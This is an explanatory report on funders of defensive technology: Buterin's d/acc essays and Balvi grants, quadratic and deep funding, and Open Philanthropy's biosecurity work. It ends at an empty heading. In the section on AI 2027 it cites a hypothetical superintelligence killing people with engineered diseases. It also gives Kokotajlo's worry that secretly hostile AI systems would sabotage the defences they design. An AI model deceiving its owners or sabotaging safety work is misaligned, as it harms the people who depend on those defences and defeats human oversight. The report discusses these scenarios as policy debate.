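# Who funds defensive technology and AI for science: Buterin, Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute and the AI for Math Fund

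## What is d/acc, and how are these funders connected to it?

d/acc is a view about which technologies people should develop first. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, introduced the term in November 2023. It is short for decentralized, democratic, differential defensive acceleration: speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. An air filter that removes viruses from a classroom fits the description, and so does a vaccine recipe that any competent laboratory can follow.

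Buterin pays for such work himself, through a fund called Balvi and through later grants. Other funders have supported similar or related projects. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded protection against pandemics. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, gives grants for AI safety and AI-driven science. The AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy runs with money from the trading firm XTX Markets, pays for AI tools for mathematicians. All of them try to speed up the development of particular technologies, but for different reasons.

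### Offence and defence

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) begins with the case for technology in general. Life expectancy rose so much over the past century that the world wars and the Spanish flu were only temporary dips, so delaying technology means more people die. But Buterin also argued that the pursuit of profit alone will not pick the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate effort.

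To decide which technologies to promote, Buterin looked at the offence-defence balance: how easy it is to cause harm with the available technology compared with preventing it. Shifting the balance towards defence saves lives directly, and he thought it also helps free societies survive. He compared Switzerland, which has mountains and very local government, with the Eurasian steppes, where invasion was easy and rule was harsh. A few selected examples do not establish a general rule, and Buterin himself gave Swiss political strategy part of the credit.

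Buterin also drew a more unusual argument from his experience with Ethereum. The Gitcoin Grants programme distributed money through quadratic funding, a matching rule that rewards the number of donors to a project more than the size of their gifts. In one round, some of the top earners were Twitter influencers whose work divided opinion. Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share, and many users hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups are fairly good at rewarding good things but bad at punishing bad ones. Defensive tools reduce the need for punishment. If vaccines arrive quickly, for instance, nobody needs to track down the people who spread a disease.

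Buterin sorted defensive technology into four domains:

- **Physical defence** covers infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis. His example was Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war. It is an awkward one for a decentralist, since a single company controls it.
- **Biological defence** includes far-UVC, short-wavelength ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne germs in occupied rooms.
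- **Cyber defence** deals with attacks where everybody can agree who the attacker is. One tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which people could prove their citizenship without revealing their identity.
- **Information defence** deals with disputes where people disagree about who is in the wrong. Buterin praised Community Notes, the Twitter feature that displays a correction when users from opposing political camps both rate it helpful.

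Real projects are harder to classify as defensive or harmful. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that many nuclear powers describe their weapons as defensive, and that most technologies have both protective and harmful uses. Buterin had already conceded that the boundary is blurry, but argued that "freedom" has blurry boundaries too and is still a useful idea. That is a fair defence of d/acc as a philosophy, but it is less helpful to a grantmaker, who must accept or reject individual projects.

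### The older idea behind it

For effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, Buterin described d/acc as a "re-branding" of differential technology development, with more weight on liberal and democratic values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom originally stated that idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He had presented an earlier version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001.

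Bostrom argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, and for something like a self-replicating machine, a single breach could be fatal. But governments and researchers have some influence over how fast and in what order technologies are developed. So he proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, he wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered a technology that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country developed it.

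Buterin's version differs from Bostrom's. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it makes rules easier to enforce, whereas Buterin fears the power it gives governments. Bostrom also called for slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up beneficial ones, but Buterin's 2023 essay said little about slowing technologies down.

Bostrom and Buterin share the principle but disagree about which technologies should come first. In the same paper, Bostrom argued for getting superintelligence early because it could help against other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Buterin regards superintelligence as the danger that most needs caution. No definition of "defensive" can resolve this disagreement, because it is about which threat is worse.

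### Three positions that leave something out

In January 2025 Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explained the term by describing what happens when people give up one part of it.

Some people want decentralized acceleration without any special concern for defence. Like the "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, they want faster technological progress across the board, but they also want power to be widely spread. Buterin objects that where attack is easy, spreading technology around leaves a constant risk of catastrophe and an opening for someone to pose as the protector and never step down. He also argues that spreading AI among many people doesn't stop AI systems from displacing people in general.

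Others would accept central control for the sake of safety. In the most extreme scenario, everyone wears a device that uploads video and audio for machines to inspect. Buterin answered that danger often comes from the centre, and cited the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that COVID-19 is airborne. In nine polls in 2023, he had also asked his social media followers whether they would rather see advanced AI monopolized or delayed by ten years for everyone, and delay won every poll. Nielsen noted that people who follow the founder of a cryptocurrency probably already dislike central control. The polls are also odd support for d/acc, because the winning option was to slow down.

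Advocates of economic degrowth take the remaining position, which keeps decentralization and defence but gives up acceleration. Buterin again objected that delay does harm, and added that it is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. He acknowledged that restraint has sometimes worked, as with nuclear non-proliferation so far, but did not expect it to work forever.

### From surviving to thriving

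The 2025 essay also widened the scope of d/acc by adding an axis from "survive" to "thrive". Buterin argued that the same science often serves both goals. Research into viruses that persist in the body may explain long COVID, and possibly part of Alzheimer's disease. Cheap, small medical scanners could help treat blood clots and cancers, and help connect brains to computers. Solar panels and batteries support clean growth and provide power when a grid fails.

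On this reading, a research tool can count as d/acc even if it protects nobody directly. Much AI for science could then qualify, but d/acc becomes a weaker filter, because most useful research can be linked to survival in some way. Buterin had already admitted in 2023 that someone could fairly accuse him of "shoehorning" some social technologies into the category of defence.

### Why defence might need donors

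Buterin has an economic reason for putting philanthropy at the centre. Clean indoor air and secure shared software are public goods, which benefit many people whether or not they pay, so markets tend to underfund them. Decentralization makes the shortage worse because companies usually earn money by controlling something, such as a patent, a closed program or a platform that customers cannot easily leave, and d/acc tries to remove those points of control. Buterin observed that the leading projects in vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and anti-ageing medicine are proprietary, which in his view damages public trust. He acknowledged that donors can be swayed by popularity and personal ties, and has worked on funding rules meant to limit both.

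Nielsen agreed that the market provides too little safety, but wanted to know how to change the market. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines earned almost none of the value they created, and he thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. A grant can rescue one project, but it doesn't change the weak financial incentive to work on safety.

Some defensive work can attract investors. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed Buterin in 2024, his first essay inspired a programme at the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First. The programme paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their company. The case for donors is therefore strongest for projects that have no obvious customer or that are meant to be open. In *The d/acc Ecosystem* (April 2026), Owocki and Schmachtenberger wrote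 that d/acc "has a funding problem" and needed better ways to work out which projects reduce harm.

### What if there is no time?

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, defenses such as vaccine platforms, air filters and secure computers would take far too long to build and install everywhere. Governments would also have to slow down dangerous technology, with rules that powerful people will resent. Buterin agreed that his first essay had offered no specific plan for this, and considered what regulation he would support if strong AI might be five years away.

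His preferred answer was legal liability. Users would be liable for the harm they cause with an AI system, since they decide how to use it. Because many users could not pay for a catastrophe, the companies that develop the system or offer it as a service would carry some liability too. Buterin also suggested holding the owners of equipment responsible if an AI hijacks it to do catastrophic damage. This rule would promote defence by giving laboratories and data centres a financial reason to secure their machines. Liability would do little about armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

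If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a way to pause industrial AI hardware, to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Each industrial AI machine would contain a trusted chip and would stop running unless it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured company or army. The scheme would not cover consumer computers.

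Buterin called both measures "temporary stopgaps" because he thinks that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. They are meant to give defences time to develop. In proposing them, he concedes the critics' main point, that defence may need time which defensive work cannot create. Requiring all three signatures would also be hard to reconcile with the decentralized half of d/acc, because any one of the three bodies could then halt most of the world's advanced AI.

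The argument resumed in 2025 over *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others. In one version, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the scenario has the attacker's technology racing ahead while everyone else's stands still. He guessed that better air quality could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, instant infection alerts threefold, and simple immune boosters by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thought enough to stop even measles. The figures are rough, and multiplying them assumes very wide adoption. Buterin still favoured slowing the development of superintelligence, ideally through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and said his case is stronger the further away superhuman AI is.

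Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that more time would help defenders. But he worried that if the most capable AI systems are secretly hostile and their owners trust them, those systems will design the protective technology and can sabotage it. He feared that a friendly rival six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month lead matters little if both a takeover and the installation of physical defences take years. The dispute depends on how concentrated AI development becomes, which testing protective equipment such as lamps cannot settle. But it does give funders a reason to act early, since defences that are already installed, such as air filters, work regardless of whose AI is ahead.

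Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since made slowing AI its first priority. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Society would still change quickly under that plan, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). But defensive projects would have about 14 years to build, instead of the six assumed in the original objection.

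### Who came first, and who uses the name

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2015 | Open Philanthropy begins its biosecurity work, some five years before COVID-19 |
| 2022 | Balvi begins |
| November 2023 | Buterin publishes the first d/acc essay |
| December 2024 | The AI for Math Fund launches |
| January 2025 | Buterin publishes the second essay |

Of these funders, only Buterin is guided mainly by d/acc, and even his Balvi fund predates the term. Open Philanthropy shares part of the reasoning, that protection should be ready before the next dangerous germ appears, but it reached that view years earlier and does not use the label.

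The Foresight Institute occasionally uses the term "d/acc". Its *November 2024 newsletter* described an evening of talks in San Francisco titled "d/acc: AI Security Salon". Its call for grant proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, gives the broader purpose of making the arrival of capable AI go well and using it to enable important science.

The AI for Math Fund aims to speed up mathematics. It is connected to defence through proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. The same software can check that a computer program does what its designers intended, and Buterin counts this checking among the defences against cyberattack.

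## What has Vitalik Buterin paid for, and how were the grants chosen?

The money behind Balvi came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. In early 2021 its creators sent Buterin half the supply as a marketing stunt. He destroyed 90 percent of his tokens, then worth more than $6 billion, according to Haig's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*. He gave the rest to CryptoRelief, a charity that Sandeep Nailwal, co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, had started that April to help India through its second wave of COVID-19. Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* valued the gift at $1 billion.

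In 2022 CryptoRelief sent $100 million back to Buterin, who used it to start Balvi. He wanted to back riskier science than the charity did, anywhere in the world. In June 2023 he announced another $100 million, with $90 million from CryptoRelief and $10 million of his own. Part of a gift for Indian relief therefore paid for research in Maryland, San Diego and Sydney. Buterin justified this on the grounds that pandemics are a global problem, and CryptoRelief still held more than $200 million for projects in India.

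### The main grants

| Recipient | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| RaDVaC | Open-source COVID-19 vaccines | $2.5 million |
| PopVax | Open-source COVID-19 vaccine | About $20 million, including money from the Gates Foundation |
| University of Maryland | Disinfecting air with ultraviolet light | $9.4 million |
| University of California San Diego | Research on airborne disease | $15 million |
| University of Connecticut | Air filters for schools | $300,000 |
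| EPIWATCH, at the University of New South Wales | Software that scans public sources for early signs of outbreaks | About US$4 million |

Balvi's first round of grants included RaDVaC, the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, which wanted to make vaccines easy to develop anywhere in the world, according to CoinGape. Roughly half the money in the table went to work on indoor air, which can protect people from germs nobody has identified yet. PopVax and the University of Maryland have published recent results.

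### PopVax: a vaccine in early human testing

The computer scientist Soham Sankaran founded PopVax, an Indian company, to make vaccines that keep working as a virus mutates. Its COVID-19 vaccine, PVX-001, uses an idea from Gardasil, the vaccine against HPV. Gardasil presents the immune system with many copies of a viral protein on a ball-shaped particle, which provokes a strong response. But the particles are hard to manufacture, and Gardasil 9 can take four years to make, according to *PopVax Goes Clinical* (Sankaran, 2026). PVX-001 contains messenger RNA that instructs the patient's cells to build the particles, and PopVax can produce a batch in a week.

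Sankaran reported that, in mice, a version based on the original coronavirus produced neutralizing antibody levels more than 20 times as high as those from the same dose of the RNA sequence in an approved first-generation vaccine. The antibodies also neutralized the Gamma, Lambda and first Omicron variants. All three had appeared by the end of 2021, so this result is encouraging but gives little evidence about the variants of 2026 and later.

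In March 2026 Buterin said on social media that the d/acc roadmap was "shipping", according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*. Nobody had yet received PopVax's vaccine in a trial, and the first two volunteers got their doses in Melbourne on 31 August. By 6 October, PopVax had vaccinated 14 of a planned 36 healthy adults and had seen no serious adverse events. A trial this small can reveal common side effects and give early data on antibodies, but it can't show whether the vaccine prevents illness.

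The vaccine is also not open yet. *More Trials, More Results—and an Open Source mRNA Vax* (Bastian, 2026) reports that PopVax plans to release the design and manufacturing instructions after the trial ends. PopVax has promised not to enforce its intellectual property against anyone who uses them to make a vaccine for a betacoronavirus, the group that includes the SARS and MERS viruses.

It is unclear whether PVX-001 would have reached a trial without Balvi. Sankaran recalls that every Indian investor he approached turned him away. However, the Gates Foundation's *PopVax Private Limited* (2021) records a $100,000 grant in October 2021, before Balvi existed, for early data on a vaccine that can be kept in an ordinary refrigerator. In November 2024, PopVax announced that Project NextGen, a US federal programme for better COVID-19 vaccines, had selected its candidate for a trial. According to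 Bastian, the next administration apparently cancelled the funding.

Balvi's money turned a small bet into a serious development programme and helped keep work on the vaccine going when the government withdrew. PopVax has since attracted funding from Renaissance Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, which suggests that other funders came to share Buterin's judgement of the company.

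### Maryland: a flu experiment in which nobody caught flu

The University of Maryland grant was meant to remove the obstacles to installing germicidal ultraviolet lamps. Maryland Today's *Record-breaking $9.4M Crypto Gift to Fund Study of Air Disinfection* described five projects by a team led by the aerosol scientist Donald Milton. The team would study public attitudes, train installers, test lamp layouts with viruses that infect only bacteria, and try the lamps in a local restaurant chain. The most ambitious project was a trial to find out whether respiratory viruses spread through the air.

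The plan was to put people with flu in a hotel room with healthy volunteers and see who fell ill. If cleaning the air with filters or ultraviolet light reduced infections, the air must have been carrying the virus. The US National Institutes of Health had already committed $15 million to the wider study, and Balvi's money would pay for the ultraviolet part.

Lai, Sobhani and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Evaluating modes of influenza transmission (EMIT-2)*. They ran four quarantines, but the first two had no usable flu patients because the 2023 season ended too early and a patient recruited in January 2024 turned out to have a different virus. In the other two, five infected people spent 82 hours in total with 11 healthy volunteers. They talked, played cards and danced in a sealed room with very little fresh air, and passed a marker pen or a tablet from hand to hand.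 None of the healthy volunteers became infected.

The researchers offered three explanations. The patients rarely coughed and released little virus. On the two days when air samples contained virus, the team estimated that each volunteer inhaled 290 to 750 copies of viral RNA, far fewer than the 10,000 to 100,000 probably needed for infection. The volunteers, whose average age was 36, may also have built up immunity over the years. Powerful fans kept the air moving, which broke up the concentrated plumes of breath that may carry much of the risk.

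CIDRAP's *Hotel experiment suggests air mixing can help curb flu transmission* emphasized the fans in its headline, but they ran in every session, so there was no still-air room for comparison. The experiment didn't test ultraviolet light as a treatment either. The team used lamps in the hallways and the sampling room to stop infections spreading through the hotel. Since nobody was infected in the test room, the experiment couldn't show whether cleaner air prevents infection, and the case for ultraviolet light still has to rest on other evidence. A fund that looks for risky projects should expect some to be inconclusive, and the findings help the next team, which now knows to recruit patients who cough and younger volunteers.

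### Who decided, and by what standard?

According to Maryland Today, Balvi prioritized getting money quickly to valuable COVID-19 projects that other funders overlooked as too early or too unusual. When the second $100 million was announced, Buterin said CryptoRelief would insist that projects open-source as much of their research as was viable. That wording allows exceptions, and openness can also depend on when a project publishes, as with PopVax's plan to publish after its first trial.

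Buterin took personal charge of the first $100 million, with help from scientific advisers. Sankaran remembers having to convince Buterin and the Balvi team to fund a vaccine company run by someone with little training in biology. A conventional review panel might well have rejected him for his background alone. The decision was quick, but the first injection came about five years after that conversation.

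Nobody in the grant process had the job of challenging Buterin's judgment, and the speed of the process doesn't excuse that weakness. He wrote the theory behind the grants, chose the projects, and publicly declared one a success before its human trial began.

Outsiders can check only part of Balvi's work. Buterin published the fund's blockchain address when he announced it, so anyone can follow its payments. But the blockchain records only transfers between accounts, not why Balvi made a grant, which applicants it refused or what the grants achieved. Most details about the grants in the table come from recipients and the press. Those grants total at most about $51 million, a quarter of the roughly $200 million Buterin announced, which is too small a share to tell whether PopVax is a typical Balvi project or an unusually good one.

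In January 2026 Buterin set aside another 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $45 million. He intended it for open and verifiable hardware, software and biotechnology, meaning products that outsiders can inspect to confirm that they work as promised. He named these fields but left the recipients to be chosen later. The funding's scope is much wider than Balvi's and closer to his 2025 version of d/acc, which aims to help people thrive as well as protect them. It still depends on one donor's judgement, though Buterin has spent years working on alternatives to that arrangement.

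### Quadratic funding: counting donors as well as dollars

Under quadratic funding, the public makes small gifts and a central pool adds to them. To find a project's ideal total, organisers take the square root of each gift, add up the roots and square the result:

total = (√gift₁ + √gift₂ + … + √giftₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100, which squares to $10,000, so the pool adds $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, which squares to $100, so the pool adds nothing. Real pools are limited, so organisers usually scale down the amounts the pool adds.

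The squares and roots address the usual problem with public goods, which is that a person deciding whether to give another dollar to a park considers only her own enjoyment. Under the formula, if she has given *c* dollars and the park's total is *F*, a small extra gift raises the total by √F/√c for every dollar she adds. She will therefore keep giving until her own benefit from one more dollar of park funding falls to √c/√F. These benefits add up to 1 across all donors, because the square roots of their gifts add up to √F. The last dollar spent on the park is then worth one dollar to all of them together, which is where economists say spending should stop.

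The proof assumes that the pool is large enough, that donors act independently and that each donor is a real person. The last assumption is the easiest to break. Someone who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts raises the project's ideal total from $100 to $10,000. Organisers therefore need identity checks and limits on how much any project can receive.

Even honest rounds can become popularity contests. Buterin acknowledged that projects have to put a lot of effort into campaigning, and that the money goes to applications people can see. A small piece of software that thousands of programs rely on may get nothing because few users know it exists. Defensive projects are likely to have the same problem, since the public sees little when an outbreak detector works.

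Gitcoin, which popularized quadratic funding, decided in early 2026 that its grants needed rebuilding. *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) proposed ending its large general rounds and spending the year on d/acc alone. Gitcoin would run three to five smaller campaigns with selected entrants, pay projects as they reached milestones and ask partners to at least match its money. It would also try convertible notes, loans that can turn into a stake in a company. A community member replied that the outline seemed to offer only $150,000 in matching funds, against operating costs of more than $1 million.

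Actual costs were lower, but the objection still holds. MathildaDV's budget report *Gitcoin DAO* (2026) put operating expenditure for the first quarter at $159,891. At that rate, a full year would cost about $640,000, more than four times the matching money.

Gitcoin soon changed its plan. The same budget report said that it was settling on a different theme, an "AI livelihood crisis". In its report for the second quarter, Gitcoin (2026) described a new consumer product meant to draw people away from screens and into offline activities. Its grants would move from open-source software towards local, in-person public goods. D/acc projects therefore lost a funder that had promised to organise a whole year around them.

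### Deep funding: a few expert judgements, extended by AI

Buterin's own answer to the popularity problem is deep funding. It relies on people who know a field, but asks them much easier questions than a grant committee would. He cited a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. People are bad at putting a value on something in isolation, he argued, but better at comparing two similar things. The method works like this:

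1. Organisers draw up a list of projects and map which ones depend on which others.
2. Jurors see two projects at a time. They say which contributed more to a shared goal, such as Ethereum's success, and by how much.
3. Anyone can submit an AI model that estimates the value of every project on the map, including those the jurors never saw.
4. Organisers compare the models with the jurors' answers. The models that fit best determine each project's share.
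5. Each project keeps part of its money and passes the rest to the software it depends on.

The organisers' update *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* gives an example of the last step. Suppose go-ethereum, a program that runs the Ethereum network, earns 10 percent of a $350,000 pool, and jurors credit it with 80 percent of its value. It keeps $28,000 of its $35,000. The other $7,000 goes to the software it relies on, so a library unknown to ordinary users can receive money without campaigning for it.

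A trial in late 2025 covered 45 Ethereum code repositories. Organisers collected about 650 to 700 comparisons, depending on the account, and have published 628. Thirty models competed, and the winner's predictions determined how the money was split. The organisers also ran a prediction market, in which traders bet on what the jurors would say. Of the ten model builders who were subsidised to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The market could be a defence against manipulation, because if a project bids up its own value, others can easily profit by betting against it.

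The jurors were the weaker part of the process. kronosapiens (2025) analysed 611 early comparisons by 51 jurors and found 89 percent agreement on which project mattered more when the candidates varied widely. Agreement fell to 63 percent for Ethereum's core projects, which are all important. That figure is based on just 60 pairs, and chance alone would produce 50 percent. Longer thought seemed to make little difference, although Buterin had hoped that giving jurors fewer questions would let them think harder about each one.

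Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' software, found similar problems in the trial. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by Niemerg, reports that the 45 jurors disagreed about which project was better 40 percent of the time. The typical juror also exaggerated, calling one project five times as valuable as another when the ratio that best fitted all the answers was only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the organisers combined that answer with the others, Solidity received about a quarter of all the money.

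More jurors would help average out such errors, but they are hard to find. The next round had 98 repositories and $350,000 to distribute, but only about 20 people had completed the full process after three months. Niemerg concluded that the main problem was motivation, and proposed requiring projects to supply a juror before they can receive money. Those jurors would be knowledgeable, but they would also have an obvious interest in the outcome.

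Niemerg's new software also shows jurors a summary of each project and an AI's recommendation. Jurors liked the summaries. The recommendations are riskier, because the jurors' answers are supposed to be an independent check on the AI models. If jurors lean on an AI's suggestion, the check partly measures how well one AI agrees with another. Deep funding also still has a central committee, though at a later stage. Three people, including one of the round's operators, decide which of the jurors' answers count.

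The organisers of deep funding have so far used it only for software. They have invited other fields to try it, and Gasquez's *Deep Funding* suggests scientific research as one possibility. Software is an unusually easy case because a program's files list the other programs it uses, while nothing similar records which experiments made a vaccine possible. The organisers recommend deep funding for dividing money among established projects and quadratic funding for discovering new ones. Neither method would have been likely to find PopVax in 2021, when it had no product for jurors to compare and no crowd of users to make small donations.

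## Why did Open Philanthropy fund masks, clean air and pathogen detection?

Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team tries to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe, above all one that could end civilization or kill everyone. The team favours masks, air cleaning and early detection because they can work against a germ nobody has seen before. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its own page, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, puts the programme at more than 140 grants and over $260 million.

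Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the team, told 80,000 Hours that he sees a 1 to 3 percent chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival within our lifetimes. There are no past cases to check that estimate against. But he also cited an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of roughly even odds that another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 will strike within 25 years. Much of the equipment he wants would help in either case.

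### Where the money went

| Recipient | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Nucleic Acid Observatory, which searches wastewater for new germs | $3.43 million |
| University of Pretoria | Far-UVC study | $754,525 |
| Blueprint Biosecurity | General support for a nonprofit that works on protective equipment, far-UVC and disinfectant vapours | $950,000 in two grants |
| Exscientia, Eradivir and the University of Utah | Drugs against viruses | $3.7 million in three grants |

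Open Philanthropy has also supported ProEquip, which is working on a stockpile of masks for workers who keep power, water and other essential services running.

The grants in the table come from a list of 25 in Open Philanthropy's database, mostly from 2023 to 2025 and worth $34.4 million in total. Judging by their titles, most of that money (about 59 percent) paid for policy work, fellowships and events, while 27 percent paid for defensive technology. The remaining 14 percent, mostly $4 million in general support for SecureBio, is hard to classify. Masks and air cleaning received about 5 percent of the total. These shares are rough because the list covers only about an eighth of the programme's spending.

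In 2025, Snyder-Beattie said that most of his budget went to prevention. That includes better screening of DNA orders and guardrails that stop AI models from helping people make weapons, while physical defences are the backup if prevention fails.

### Protection against an unknown germ

In October 2025 Snyder-Beattie set out that backup plan as four "pillars":

1. Protective equipment, mainly masks, keeps essential workers alive and at work.
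2. Protected buildings give people somewhere safe to take the equipment off.
3. Detection reveals a germ that spreads widely before it makes people ill.
4. Medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, eventually let normal life resume.

Masks, clean air and pathogen detection give developers more time to produce medicines. Vaccine developers hope to cut the wait for a new vaccine to 100 days, but according to Snyder-Beattie's figures, the Omicron variant infected about 80 percent of China's population in six weeks.

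Snyder-Beattie wants defences that are pathogen-agnostic, meaning that they work against many germs without anyone knowing in advance which one will appear. These defences rely on the fact that all germs have to get into a body to do harm. He thinks the more obvious plan of listing the most dangerous germs and preparing a vaccine for each may work for natural diseases, but not against a deliberate attacker, who can choose something that isn't on the list.

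*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* argues that breathing is the hardest route of infection to block. People can sterilize water, food and surfaces, and skin is a good barrier. Rich countries have largely eliminated waterborne epidemics but still suffer pandemics of respiratory disease.

The most extreme threat he considers is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognize them, and they could persist in soil and dust, so avoiding sick people would not be enough. Nearly all scientists in the field now agree that nobody should make them. Mirror bacteria are the main reason for the buildings pillar, because a person alone at home is already fairly safe in an ordinary pandemic.

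### Can the defender win?

Snyder-Beattie concedes that attackers have a cost advantage of perhaps 1,000 to 1 or more. But he treats whether a defender who is willing to pay can succeed as a separate question. For decades no amount of money could stop a nuclear missile, but a wall or a good filter can stop a germ, and germs are so small that heat, ultraviolet light or a chemical vapour can destroy them.

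He pictures ten people in ten connected boxes. An attacker who infects one may well kill that person, but the defender can save the other nine by blocking the connections. The argument is persuasive for individuals, but societies are harder to protect because the people in the boxes still need food, electricity and clean water, so some of them have to come out.

Snyder-Beattie's argument for medicines, the "wrench hypothesis", is more speculative. Anything that copies itself must take in nutrients and run delicate machinery, so some molecule should be able to jam it, as antibiotics jam bacteria. The defender moves second and can try many molecules at once. An attacker could use the same tools to design new poisons, but these wouldn't multiply as pathogens do. Snyder-Beattie thinks the technology for finding such medicines quickly is a long way off, and certainly further than the two and a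 half years he allowed for the rest of the plan.

He admits that much of the plan works only "on paper", that he had never worn one of his recommended masks for a full working week, and that people will make mistakes. He says the plan could also fail if a biological attack coincided with a nuclear war or with cyberattacks on infrastructure, and that mirror bacteria might destroy crops while people sheltered from them.

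### What would a mask for everyone cost?

Snyder-Beattie recommends an elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. By his account the filters last six months in daily use, whereas hospital workers typically change a disposable N95 mask every day. Current tests suggest the mask itself lasts 20 years in storage. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had paid about $50 for one. Snyder-Beattie is "reasonably confident" of getting the price down to $10 with cheaper silicone, a simpler design and mass production.

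At $10, a mask that lasts 20 years costs 50 cents per person per year. For 340 million Americans that comes to $170 million a year. But Snyder-Beattie has himself put the current price of such masks at roughly $20 to $80, which changes the sum considerably:

| Price per mask | Per person per year | US total per year | US total up front |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.50 | $170 million | $3.4 billion |
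| $20 | $1 | $340 million | $6.8 billion |
| $80 | $4 | $1.36 billion | $27.2 billion |

If the masks last only ten years, the annual figures double. The table also leaves out storage, delivery and spare filters. Even so, a government could afford the masks at any of these prices, since every annual figure is well below the roughly $10 billion a year that Snyder-Beattie says the United States spends on missile defence.

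The price of a mask matters much more for private donors. Snyder-Beattie suggested that philanthropists could buy 30 million masks for essential workers. At $10 each, these would cost $300 million, about three times the biosecurity programme's planned spending for 2026. At the $50 Wiblin paid, they would cost $1.5 billion, about 15 times that spending.

### Why two masks protect so much better than one

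A mask with a protection factor of 100 lets through one particle in 100. If a sick person and a healthy person both wear one, only one in 10,000 of the particles the sick person breathes out gets through both masks. Snyder-Beattie believes this would block even measles.

The two masks' protection multiplies only if the sick person's mask filters outgoing air, and some models have a valve that lets that air escape unfiltered. Against germs already in the environment, only the wearer's mask helps, so the factor is just 100. Both masks must also seal well. Snyder-Beattie said the model he showed fits about 90 percent of faces without training, but beards are a problem.

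The biggest assumption is that people keep their masks on. If two colleagues spend a tenth of their time together eating lunch with their masks off, they get at least a tenth of the exposure they would have had without masks, so even perfect masks cannot cut their exposure more than tenfold. During COVID-19 many people wore masks badly or not at all. Snyder-Beattie expects much better behaviour if infection means near-certain death. That is plausible, but it would not help in a milder pandemic.

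He also said that $50 million of masks could mean "no more pandemics in Norway", which goes too far, because stored masks protect nobody until people know there is an outbreak.

### Noticing an outbreak in time

Doctors usually find a new disease when patients arrive with unexplained symptoms. That worked fairly well in Wuhan, where scientists sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first cluster of cases. It fails for infections that spread without noticeable symptoms. HIV spread for decades before anyone discovered it, because serious symptoms typically take eight to ten years to appear.

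The Nucleic Acid Observatory therefore looks for germs in people who may feel well. It takes samples from more than 20 wastewater systems across the United States and has tried swabbing passengers in the Boston subway. Its method, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one disease at a time. In one Missouri city it found about as much influenza C, which doctors rarely test for, as influenza A. This is good evidence that the method detects what ordinary testing misses. It is not yet fully pathogen-agnostic, because the team filters out most bacteria to make viruses easier to find.

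The weak point of pathogen detection is speed. In August 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of that year the observatory would be able to detect a new germ before it had infected 1 percent of a population, which he called "not very good". If infections doubled every three days, half the population would be infected about 17 days after detection at 1 percent, or about 27 days after detection at 0.1 percent. Wiblin pointed out that gaining those ten days would require roughly ten times as much sequencing, at ten times the cost. Snyder-Beattie agreed that this is a big problem and doesn't expect sequencing to contain an outbreak by itself.

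### Filters or lamps?

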